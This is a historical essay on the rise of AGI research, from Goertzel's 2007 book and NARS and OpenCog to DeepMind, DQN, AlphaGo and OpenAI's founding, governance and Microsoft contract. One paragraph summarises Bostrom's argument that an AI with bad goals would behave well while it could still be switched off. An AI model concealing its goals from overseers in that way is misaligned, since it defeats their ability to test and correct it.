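*Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) took about five years to appear, and sources disagree about the date. Goertzel remembers 2005, but Springer released the hardcover on 30 November 2006 with a 2007 copyright date, which is why people usually cite it as a 2007 book. Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that this kind of research had not had a name before, and they distinguished it from ordinary AI research by its focus on "engineering general intelligence in the short term".

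The contributors had little else in common. Goertzel and Pennachin included chapters by Wang on logic and Hugo de Garis on artificial brains, and two by Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of them about a program that could rewrite any part of itself after proving that the change would help. Marcus Hutter, who was then supervising Legg's doctorate, wrote about a mathematically ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power. Legg's formal definition of intelligence came out of this work. Yudkowsky, one of the people most worried about AGI, also helped to launch the name by contributing a long chapter.

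### A workshop, a conference and a journal

Goertzel might never have organised any meetings without Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was living forever. In about 2005, Goertzel persuaded Klein that AGI was a good route to immortality because it could solve the biological problems. Klein tried to raise money for Goertzel's research, with little success. Klein decided that investors wouldn't fund AGI until it had a better reputation, and that a conference might give it one.

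They held a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and paid for it themselves, mostly with Klein's money. About 40 researchers came, according to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field that Wang (2007) has kept updating. In the workshop's proceedings, *Advances in artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Wang (2007) conceded that nobody had yet built a program with roughly human-level general intelligence, but argued that researchers now had enough tools to think about one in detail. They also answered standard objections, including that AGI was nothing but hype and that it was too early to work on it.

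Goertzel told Muehlhauser that at the workshop he realised many AI researchers had ambitions and even projects in AGI that they hid because of "the reputation risk". This is the most direct evidence of stigma from the period, but it doesn't show how common such researchers were in the field as a whole. Goertzel had invited people from his own small network to a meeting about AGI, so his guests were more likely than most to be interested in it.

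Wang notes that calls for general-purpose systems reappeared in mainstream AI between about 2004 and 2007, and describes the topic as less taboo by then, "though still far from popular". Nilsson, who objected openly to narrow research, had an established career and less to lose than a student or new lecturer.

The first full AGI conference took place at the University of Memphis in 2008, and it became an annual event. Goertzel wrote individually to researchers he thought would be sympathetic, including some he had never met. The organisers later offered keynotes to people who did relevant work but wouldn't have submitted a paper to an AGI conference. Wang launched the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* in 2009 and chose to publish a few good papers rather than many. The journal was not yet in the citation index that many universities use to judge staff, so academics often got no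 credit for publishing there.

Goertzel insisted that the conferences stay neutral between approaches. Earlier discussions of human-level AI had often tied the goal to a method, as McCarthy did with logic, but Goertzel wanted a community that shared only the goal. Wang's introduction describes some projects that tried to copy the structure of the brain and others that tried to imitate human behaviour or mental functions. Wang's own project started from general principles of rational thought.

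This openness was probably necessary, because no single approach had enough supporters to fill a conference. It also made failure hard to see, because AGI researchers had no shared measure like speech recognition's word error rate and could all report progress by their own standards. Even in September 2026, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) still had to compare OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a collection of tests and definitions.

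### Wang's NARS

Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) is based on the assumption that a mind never has enough knowledge or time. Every belief in the system is therefore open to revision and carries two numbers, frequency and confidence. Frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the belief. Confidence rises with the amount of evidence, and in the usual version equals n/(n + 1) for n pieces of evidence.

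Suppose the system has observed ten ravens, nine of them black. Its belief that ravens are black has a frequency of 9/10 = 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, about 0.91. If it then receives evidence of two white ravens, it adds this to the earlier evidence, and the frequency drops to 9/12 = 0.75 while the confidence rises slightly to 12/13, about 0.92. After a single black raven, the frequency would be 1 but the confidence only 0.5.

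NARS gives each belief it derives its own frequency and confidence. Suppose it has the beliefs that ravens are birds, with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, and that birds fly, with frequency 0.9 and confidence 0.9. It can then conclude that ravens fly. The new frequency is the product of the two frequencies, 0.9, and the new confidence is the product of all four numbers, about 0.73. A long chain of such steps therefore produces a conclusion with low confidence.

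NARS can also generalise. Given that ravens are birds and that ravens fly, it may infer that birds fly. Ravens are only one kind of bird, so the inference rule gives this conclusion a confidence below 0.5. Further cases can then strengthen or undermine it.

The system also has to choose what to process. At each step it picks a task and a related belief, favouring those with high priority, draws a conclusion from them and stores it. Beliefs that go unused lose priority, and the system eventually deletes them. When asked a question, NARS reports the best answer it has found so far and may improve on it later. This design addresses the combinatorial explosion that had limited GPS, because the system never tries to search every possibility. As a result, it may miss an answer that follows directly from its beliefs.

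### Novamente and OpenCog

Goertzel thought one method would not be enough. After Webmind failed, he and Pennachin designed the Novamente AI Engine. In 2008 they released parts of it as the basis of OpenCog, a free software project that the Singularity Institute helped support. OpenCog was built around a shared store of nodes and links. A node might stand for a ball, and a link might record that balls are a kind of toy. Each node and link had one number for how likely it was to be true and another for how much attention it deserved.

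Several programs worked on this store at once. Goertzel's team used them to control animals in virtual worlds. For example, a virtual dog might learn to fetch from an owner who throws a ball, demonstrates what to do, and rewards the dog when it gets something right. One component writes short action programs, such as "go to the ball, pick it up, go to the owner, drop it", then makes small changes to the best ones and keeps the versions that earn more reward. The attention system raises the priority of the ball and the owner, which are connected with the reward, and lets the priority of the trees in the background fall.

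Then the owner throws a stick. The dog has no experience with sticks, but sticks and balls are both small things it can carry, so the reasoning component estimates that the same program will probably work. The program-writing component can start from that program instead of from nothing. Goertzel expected this kind of mutual help to keep each method's search from becoming unmanageably large.

The idea is attractive but was very difficult to test. Wang quotes the developers' hypothesis that the design, "if this design is fully implemented" and tested on a large enough network of computers, would reach and then exceed human-level intelligence. Results from a partial system could neither confirm nor refute this prediction. The same had been true of Webmind. NARS had a simpler core that others could examine rule by rule, but its good behaviour on small examples didn't show that it would learn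 enough from the world to become generally intelligent.

### The methods they passed over

Neither design led to the general systems of the 2020s, which came from large neural networks. A few members of this community did work on neural networks. In 1997 Schmidhuber's group published an important type of network for handling sequences, and de Garis wanted to evolve networks for his artificial brains. But most of the prominent projects relied on explicit knowledge, logic and separate modules for separate mental functions. Goertzel described Webmind's move away from its early "neural net" methods as a sign that "we knew what we were doing better".

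Webmind's decision to abandon its attempt to extract language from text looks worst in hindsight, because large language models later succeeded with a similar approach. It was reasonable at the time, since the company had perhaps a few dozen computers and would soon run out of money, and nobody else had made the idea work well either. Goertzel's team could not have known how much the same general approach would improve with more data and computing power.

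Their view of the field probably made the oversight more likely. They had defined themselves against narrow AI, and a network that labelled pictures or predicted words looked like more narrow AI. They expected generality to come from a design that covered all the parts of a mind, so a system with one simple training task seemed unpromising.

The researchers who developed deep learning were also out of fashion, but they mostly avoided the Singularity and its enthusiasts. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio worked in universities and published in machine-learning venues. In their 2007 chapter "Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI", Bengio and LeCun argued that networks with many layers could learn the complicated behaviour that intelligence requires. They had a broad ambition but did not call it AGI.

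## 2010 to 2016: DeepMind takes the goal into Google

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, finished his doctorate in Lugano in 2008. His thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won a $10,000 "Singularity Prize", as his supervisor Marcus Hutter records in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). Legg then joined the Gatsby unit at University College London, where researchers use mathematics to study how brains learn. The post was respectable, but Legg recalls that other researchers rolled their eyes at his main interest.

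At the Gatsby unit he met Demis Hassabis, who wanted to build the same thing. Hassabis had been a child chess prodigy, programmed the best-selling game *Theme Park* at 17, ran a games studio and then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, according to Edge's *Demis Hassabis*. In 2010 the two men founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's family. Hassabis's plan for the company was to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else" (London Review of Books, 2016). The transhumanists had wanted general intelligence for much the same reason.

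Hassabis had already announced the goal in public, with some difficulty. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes him at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010, starting to explain that he would discuss approaches to building something, and stalling before the word "AGI". The pause is thin evidence of stigma, since nervous speakers pause for many reasons, though the audience was about as friendly to the goal as he could have found.

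### Money from the Singularity circle

The summit was also a good place to find an investor. Peter Thiel, who had made his fortune from PayPal and Facebook, paid for the conference and was a major donor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The institute's staff told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel.

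According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel through Yudkowsky's conference. Business Insider, retelling a *New York Times* account, reports that they talked at a party in Thiel's house. Hassabis had prepared for a year. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the bishop and the knight instead of pitching a company. Players value the two pieces equally, although their strengths are quite different. Thiel invited the three founders back the next day and eventually invested about $2.25 million, nine times what he had given the institute in the year it described to GiveWell.

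Yudkowsky warned about the dangers of AGI, but his conference helped finance DeepMind, the first well-funded company that set out to build it. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who shared Yudkowsky's fears, also invested. In what is evidently his own comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he writes that his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

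By the funding test, then, DeepMind began on the fringe. Its early backers included people who already believed that AGI was possible and important.

### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

DeepMind's founders had a precise statement of what they were trying to build, which most earlier AGI projects lacked. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions of intelligence, condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed that definition as a formula.

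As in reinforcement learning, an agent acts and an environment sends back observations and rewards. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but it may be zero or two if they are biased, and an intelligent player would notice the bias after a while and change its guess. Almost any task fits this format if someone can attach a reward to it.

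An agent that excels at one such game may be useless at the next, so Legg and Hutter add up its performance over all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap this total at 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

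There are infinitely many environments, so equal weights would not give a usable total. Legg and Hutter justify their choice of weights with Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an IQ test. Because Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments most of the weight, an agent that expects its environment to be simple will do well on it.

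If there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 3 and a complex one with K = 5, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32.

| Agent | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the complex environment | Plain average | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.116 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.6/8 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.103 |

Agent B is much better on average, but A wins because the simple environment counts four times as much. An environment whose shortest program is 20 bits longer than another's gets about a millionth of the weight, and a program that described an office job would be far longer than one that described a coin game. Strictly applied, the formula therefore gives a lot of weight to elementary puzzles and almost none to any particular kind of skilled work.

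Legg and Hutter partly intended this. They note that Deep Blue would score very low, since it earns no reward outside chess and chess has a small weight in the score. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward would beat it. They also admit that they don't know how a person would score, and that some learning algorithms might do better, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. Legg's later definition of AGI is considerably more human-centred, since it takes ordinary people as its standard.

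Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because nobody can calculate K. If a program could find the K of any string of digits, a programmer could use it to write a second program that searches for the first string with a K above a million bits and prints it. The second program might be only a few thousand bits long, but it would print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print. This contradiction means the first program cannot exist. A researcher who finds a short description of an environment therefore knows that K is no larger than that description's length, but has no general way to rule out a shorter one.

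Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the measure into a usable test. By then Legg gave DeepMind as his affiliation. Legg and Veness generated random programs, treated each as an environment and averaged an agent's rewards. Random bits are more likely to produce a particular short program than a particular long one, so the sampling roughly reproduces the measure's weights. They argued that without a precise definition, people trying to build general intelligence would have no reliable way to measure progress, a problem Webmind and OpenCog had.

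Critics have mostly objected to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter himself found a more technical problem. A program's length depends on the programming language, and a few bits are enough to matter, even if the difference between reasonable languages is small, as Legg and Hutter had argued. If another language gave the complex environment in the table K = 3 and the simple one K = 5, A would score about 0.041 and B about 0.131. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which was meant to be universal, is subjective.

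The formula committed Legg to the view that the machine to build was a single learning agent that could be placed in an unfamiliar environment and work out from rewards what to do. Most of the projects at the early AGI conferences had started instead from a list of the parts a mind should have. The formula was not a practical way to measure DeepMind's day-to-day progress.

### AlexNet and the Atari player

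DeepMind also had better timing than Webmind. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest, where programs had to name the main object in a photograph from a list of 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per photograph. AlexNet missed the right answer on 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. The network had learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two gaming graphics cards.

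AlexNet was narrow AI, and its makers did not claim otherwise. But its lead over rival systems persuaded most computer vision researchers to switch to deep learning within a few years, and Google bought the three researchers' small company in 2013. AlexNet also gave DeepMind a component it needed, since a network that can recognise objects in photographs can also pick out a ball and a paddle on a screen.

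The harder part was deciding what to do about the ball. AlexNet had a correct label for every training picture, whereas a game player gets only a score, often long after the move that earned it. DeepMind's answer was the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. It appeared in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and then, in an improved version, in *Nature*, where Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, reported results on 49 games. It works like this:

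1. The network receives the four most recent screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels.
2. For each available joystick action, it outputs an estimate of the total score still to come if the player takes that action now. Points further in the future count for slightly less.
3. The system usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Occasionally it picks one at random, because otherwise it would never discover anything better.
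4. It stores the screens, the action, any points scored and the screens that followed.
5. It draws a random batch of stored experiences and adjusts the network so that each old estimate moves closer to what the experience suggests it should have been.

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Suppose the network estimates that moving left is worth 2 points. The system moves left, scores 1 point and reaches a position where the network values the best action at 1.5. With future points discounted by 1%, the new estimate for moving left is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5, or about 2.49, so training raises the original estimate a little. After millions of such corrections, the estimates for earlier moves reflect the points those moves made possible.

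Researchers had known this basic method, Q-learning, since 1989, but it tended to become unstable with neural networks. Consecutive screens are nearly identical, and the network's current behaviour determines which screens come next, so a player that has started moving left mostly gets data about the left side of the screen. Training on old experiences drawn at random breaks up these runs. The network also produces both the estimate and the target used to correct it, so each correction shifts the target. The *Nature* version calculates targets with an older copy of the network and updates that copy only periodically. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that performance deteriorated severely when they switched off the replay of old experiences.

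DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. Mnih and colleagues also scored it on a scale where random play was 0% and a professional games tester was 100%. It scored above 75%, which they defined as human level, on 29 games. In *Breakout*, it learned to tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball behind the bricks, where the ball could destroy many of them without being hit again.

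The term "human-level" needs qualification. The human tester had about two hours to practise each game, while DQN had the equivalent of about 38 days. DQN also did hardly better than random play at *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must get past several hazards to fetch a key before scoring anything. A system that learns only from points and explores by pressing random buttons almost never scores a point to learn from in that game.

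The bigger limitation is that DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the 49 games. The method, network layout and settings were the same throughout, but the network that had mastered *Breakout* could not play *Pong*. Legg and Hutter's measure does not penalise this, because it scores how well an agent learns each environment from scratch. It treats the whole learning procedure as the agent, and on that view DQN was a real, if small, step towards generality. DQN is much less impressive if AGI means a system that can already do many things and carry what it learned from one to the next.

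### Google buys the company

Google confirmed on 27 January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind, a month after the first Atari paper came out, but declined to name a price. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) cited Re/code's figure of $400 million. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (AFP, 2014) gave a range of $400 million to $500 million, and *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported more than $500 million. The Times Magazine later put the price at £400 million, about $660 million at the exchange rate of the time. Even the lowest of these figures is over 170 times what Thiel had invested.

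It is hard to say how much of that was a bet on AGI. Re/code's sources described the deal as largely a way to acquire talented staff, and after AlexNet several companies were competing for the few people who could train deep networks. Facebook had wanted DeepMind too. But Google's chief executive, Larry Page, led the deal himself, and he had been talking since 2000 about artificial intelligence as the ultimate version of Google.

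Efrati also reported an unusual condition. Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to guard against abuse of the technology. It never published the members' names. Journalists later reported that the board met once, in 2015, at Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and then lapsed. (Musk had invested in DeepMind, and his alarm at Google's control of it helped to bring about OpenAI.)

DeepMind and Google apparently also made a more specific agreement. Futurism, summarising Hodson's article, describes safeguards and review boards from the time of the sale that could give Hassabis and his team, rather than Google, control of AGI if they ever built it. If that is right, Google had signed terms that treated AGI as a real possibility. Neither side has published the text. Some of Hodson's anonymous sources doubted that DeepMind would ever succeed, and Google may have thought it was giving up very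 little. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for more legal independence and that Google had turned it down.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind became famous two years after the sale for a result in the board game Go. A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 10^360 possible sequences. The combinatorial explosion that had stopped GPS is therefore far worse in Go than in chess, and Deep Blue's approach of searching very widely could not work.

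David Silver led the development of AlphaGo, which used two kinds of neural network to reduce the search. One suggested a handful of plausible moves, so the program could ignore the rest. It learned first from 30 million positions in games between strong human players, then by playing against versions of itself. The other estimated the chance of winning from a given position, so the program did not have to play every line out to the end. AlphaGo learned most of its guidance from examples and practice, whereas GPS had needed a hand-written table.

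In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. Many experts had expected such a win to take another decade. In the second game AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Commentators who first thought the move was a mistake later decided it was brilliant.

By Legg and Hutter's reasoning about Deep Blue, AlphaGo was a very unintelligent machine, since it could only play Go. DeepMind argued that AlphaGo mattered because its methods could in principle work on other problems. The London Review of Books called DeepMind's algorithm "almost completely generic" and said that applying it to the cooling systems of a Google data centre had cut the electricity bill by up to 40%. DeepMind claimed a 40% cut only in the energy used for cooling, which is part of the bill, and engineers had to train separate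 networks on the data centre's sensor readings. Still, DeepMind was making progress on video games, Go and industrial cooling with closely related tools, which expert systems had never done across such different problems.

### What the purchase changed

The clearest change was in who employed people to work on AGI. Before 2014 they had worked mostly at places they had founded themselves. Afterwards Hassabis led what Edge's biography calls Google's "general AI efforts", and by 2018 DeepMind had 700 staff, 400 of them with doctorates, according to The Times Magazine. They may not all have cared about AGI, since a specialist in reinforcement learning could join for the colleagues, the computers and the salary, but they were working for a company whose founders had said its purpose was to build AGI.

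DeepMind's funding changed almost as much. The purchase price went to its shareholders, but its researchers gained a parent company that could pay for years of work that brought in little revenue. Google had ordinary commercial reasons to fund this work. When Kumaran and Hassabis described DQN on Google's research blog, they invited readers to imagine asking the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe.

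*Nature* published both DQN and AlphaGo, so the work had also moved beyond self-organised conferences. In the opening paragraphs of the DQN paper, Mnih and colleagues called a single algorithm for many challenging tasks a central goal of "general artificial intelligence" and cited Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Eight years earlier, interest in that measure had been confined to a small group that included the contributors to Goertzel's book.

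DeepMind's founders were open about AGI in talks and interviews, but the company often chose a milder phrase in print. Its researchers wrote "general artificial intelligence" rather than "artificial general intelligence", and Google's blog post referred to a "general purpose learning agent". At the time of the sale, DeepMind's one-page website described it as "a cutting edge artificial intelligence company". DeepMind's staff could now work on AGI without risking their careers, but few researchers elsewhere had that security. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, rejected the term "AGI" because he considered human intelligence to be specialised. In May 2015 he, Bengio and Hinton published a review of deep learning in *Nature* that discussed the future of artificial intelligence but did not mention AGI.

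Governments, like most researchers, were not ready to plan for general AI. South Korea announced a fund of about $860 million within days of Lee's defeat, but it was for AI as a whole. The October 2016 White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* discussed general AI explicitly, but concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy.

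## OpenAI, and the contract that had to define AGI, 2014 to 2026

In July 2014, six months after Google bought DeepMind, Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might follow if someone built a machine far cleverer than people. Much of the argument was familiar from Yudkowsky's writing, but Bostrom explained more fully why testing might not help. A machine with bad goals has a reason to behave well while its makers can still switch it off, so good behaviour in a laboratory would reveal little about what it would do once it was stronger.

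The book is dense and philosophical, but it became a bestseller. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that August and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that people developing AI were "summoning the demon". In a February 2015 blog post, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised the book and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

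Many AI researchers thought the worry was premature. Rodney Brooks wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI emerging in the next few hundred years. Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's deep learning team and now led research at the Chinese company Baidu, said in March 2015 that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. His comparison holds only if people can wait until a problem is close and still have time to solve it. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, later replied that a better comparison was a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Russell was right that people were already trying to build AGI, since that was DeepMind's purpose, but this didn't show that they were close to succeeding.

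In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit co-founded by Jaan Tallinn, brought the two camps together in Puerto Rico. Musk, Bostrom, Hassabis, Legg and academic researchers attended. The open letter that followed called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". It made no forecast about AGI, so people who disagreed on the subject could sign it. Signatories included Hassabis, Yann LeCun and the president of the AAAI. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

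### "Someone other than Google"

Altman responded to the danger by proposing to build the machine first. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of correspondence released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement". He proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use it when the right use wasn't obvious, and Musk replied "Agree on all".

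Testifying in 2026, Musk traced OpenAI's origins to an insult from Google's Larry Page, who he said had once called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly prefers humans to machines (Fortune, 2026). Musk was a party to the lawsuit and was recalling a private conversation, but his emails from the time do show that he feared Google's new subsidiary, DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

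Even if Altman was right that someone would build AGI and that Google should not be first, a second laboratory would help only if it could overtake Google without making both of them hurry. OpenAI's first week suggests how hard that would be. Brockman had been offering researchers $175,000 a year. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI announced itself, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make them all large counteroffers, and OpenAI added $100,000 to each salary. Some recruits could have earned far more elsewhere. According to Brockman's notes, one had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. By then, strong researchers would take a pay cut to join a laboratory whose founders meant it to build general AI.

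The founders were a little more careful in public, as DeepMind had been. They drafted the announcement's opening lines around "digital intelligence", and Brockman wanted a message that would appeal to the research community.

They also exaggerated their funds. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't give. According to Fortune (2024), Musk gave the non-profit less than $45 million and other donors gave it over $90 million, in total roughly a seventh of the amount announced.

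The company's name was misleading too. In January 2016, when OpenAI was three weeks old, an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that giving AI technology away might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, the AlexNet co-author who had left Google to join OpenAI, argued that if a machine can improve itself very suddenly, and a safe machine is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps any unscrupulous person with enough computers. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, but that sharing its science would help it recruit in the meantime. He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from the results. Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

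### Who would control it

Sutskever at first thought that AGI depended mainly on new ideas. In February 2016 he told Musk that large clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less than talented people. By July 2017 he had decided that even clever ideas would not produce AGI on computers that were too slow. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published, he estimated that AGI would require less than $10 billion in hardware. He also predicted, wrongly, that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years.

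The hardware budget alone was far more than a charity could hope to raise. Brockman wrote in his journal that Musk expected donors to "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion figure. Two months later, in January 2018, Brockman reported that the people he and Sutskever were meeting had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". He may have overstated their interest, because he was trying to persuade Musk that OpenAI had a future, but if he was even roughly right, investors were more willing than philanthropists to fund AGI.

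By then the founders had agreed that they needed a for-profit company but had fallen out over who would run it. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said that Musk feared Hassabis might create one, and that they feared any structure that gave Musk absolute control might lead to one too. Musk broke off the talks that afternoon.

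The original plan had left this question open. People who agreed that someone other than Google should build AGI had not agreed on who, and they could put off the disagreement while AGI seemed distant and cheap to build. Sutskever and Brockman also admitted in the same email that the prospect of a financial return had been driving their decisions. Altman later testified that he had wanted to stand up for them over how the shares were divided, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

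Musk left the board in February 2018, after telling the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and sued OpenAI a year later for abandoning its charitable purpose. When the case came to trial in Oakland in April 2026, he wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's non-profit, the for-profit company dismantled, and Altman and Brockman dismissed, as Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR.

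Brockman's journal was among Musk's best evidence. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that if he said they were committed to the non-profit and they converted it three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of the entry and argues that he was explaining why they should not make that commitment, which the company says they never made. The fuller text supports this reading of that line, but Brockman also worries in it that Musk could "correctly" accuse them of not being honest about still wanting a for-profit company without him.

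The court did not decide who was right about the promise. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors found after two hours of deliberation that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable trust also failed, Fortune (2026) reported. The exhibits matter more to historians than the verdict, though each side chose which passages to publicise.

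### The Charter and the capped return

Two months after Musk left, OpenAI published its Charter, which gave the company the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Charter defined AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that works well as a statement of purpose.

It is much less clear as a test. "Most" could mean most kinds of job, most working hours or most wages. In an economy where 40% of workers do their jobs at a computer and earn 60% of all pay, a machine that outperformed all of them but couldn't do physical work would beat people at most of the work if an assessor weighted it by pay, but at less than half if the assessor counted workers. Like Legg's definition, it doesn't specify which people the machine has to match. It also leaves open whether doing slightly worse work at a hundredth of the price counts as outperforming.

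The Charter contained a promise that depended on this definition. If another project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The founders made this promise to address the danger of a race, but nobody outside OpenAI could enforce it, and OpenAI would be the judge of the rival's values and chances of success.

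In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, the company that the founders had been unable to agree on with Musk (OpenAI, 2019). It could take investors' money and give employees shares, but what each could earn was capped. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. For example, if an investor put in $10 million and their share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, they would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get $500 million. The non-profit's board controlled the company, and only directors without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

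The cap makes sense mostly as a plan for AGI. Very few investments return 100 times the original stake, so the limit would matter only if OpenAI built something extraordinarily valuable, and in that case most of the value would go to the charity. The founders wrote that they hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI". Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in an email made public in the Musk case that the cap exceeded the value of 90% of public companies, so she doubted that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

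### What Microsoft bought in 2019

Hood was commenting because Microsoft was about to invest. That July, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would put in $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI needed money before AGI arrived and didn't want to become a product company, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", in the words of an OpenAI web page that Fortune (2024) quotes.

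OpenAI's wording suggests that under this clause Microsoft would keep the earlier technology but have no claim on the AGI. People often describe the clause more broadly, as cancelling all of Microsoft's rights. The commercial difference might be small, because few customers would pay much for the old models once a far better one existed.

The announcement described AGI differently from the Charter, as a machine that would master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one human, like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. A system that did most jobs slightly better than an ordinary worker would meet the Charter's definition but not this one. A system that equalled the best chemist, lawyer and composer but could do no physical work might meet only the announcement's. The contract itself apparently repeated the Charter's wording almost exactly, according to techyes'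 *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), which reports that the 36-page agreement became public as a trial exhibit.

Microsoft could sign because it was mainly interested in catching up with Google and selling computing power, not in AGI. GeekWire, a technology news site that went through more than 200 of the court documents, found an email from early 2018 in which Microsoft's head of AI research recalled visiting OpenAI and seeing no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". The company changed its mind because of Google. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Satya Nadella, the chief executive, that he was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training models. Both also thought OpenAI's work on language models was more promising than the alternatives. Hood expected the main financial return to come from selling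 OpenAI computing power.

The AGI term is weak evidence that Microsoft believed in the goal, since the company gave up very little by agreeing to it if AGI was decades away. Microsoft had also supplied 85% of the investors' capital, which protected it by giving it an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure.

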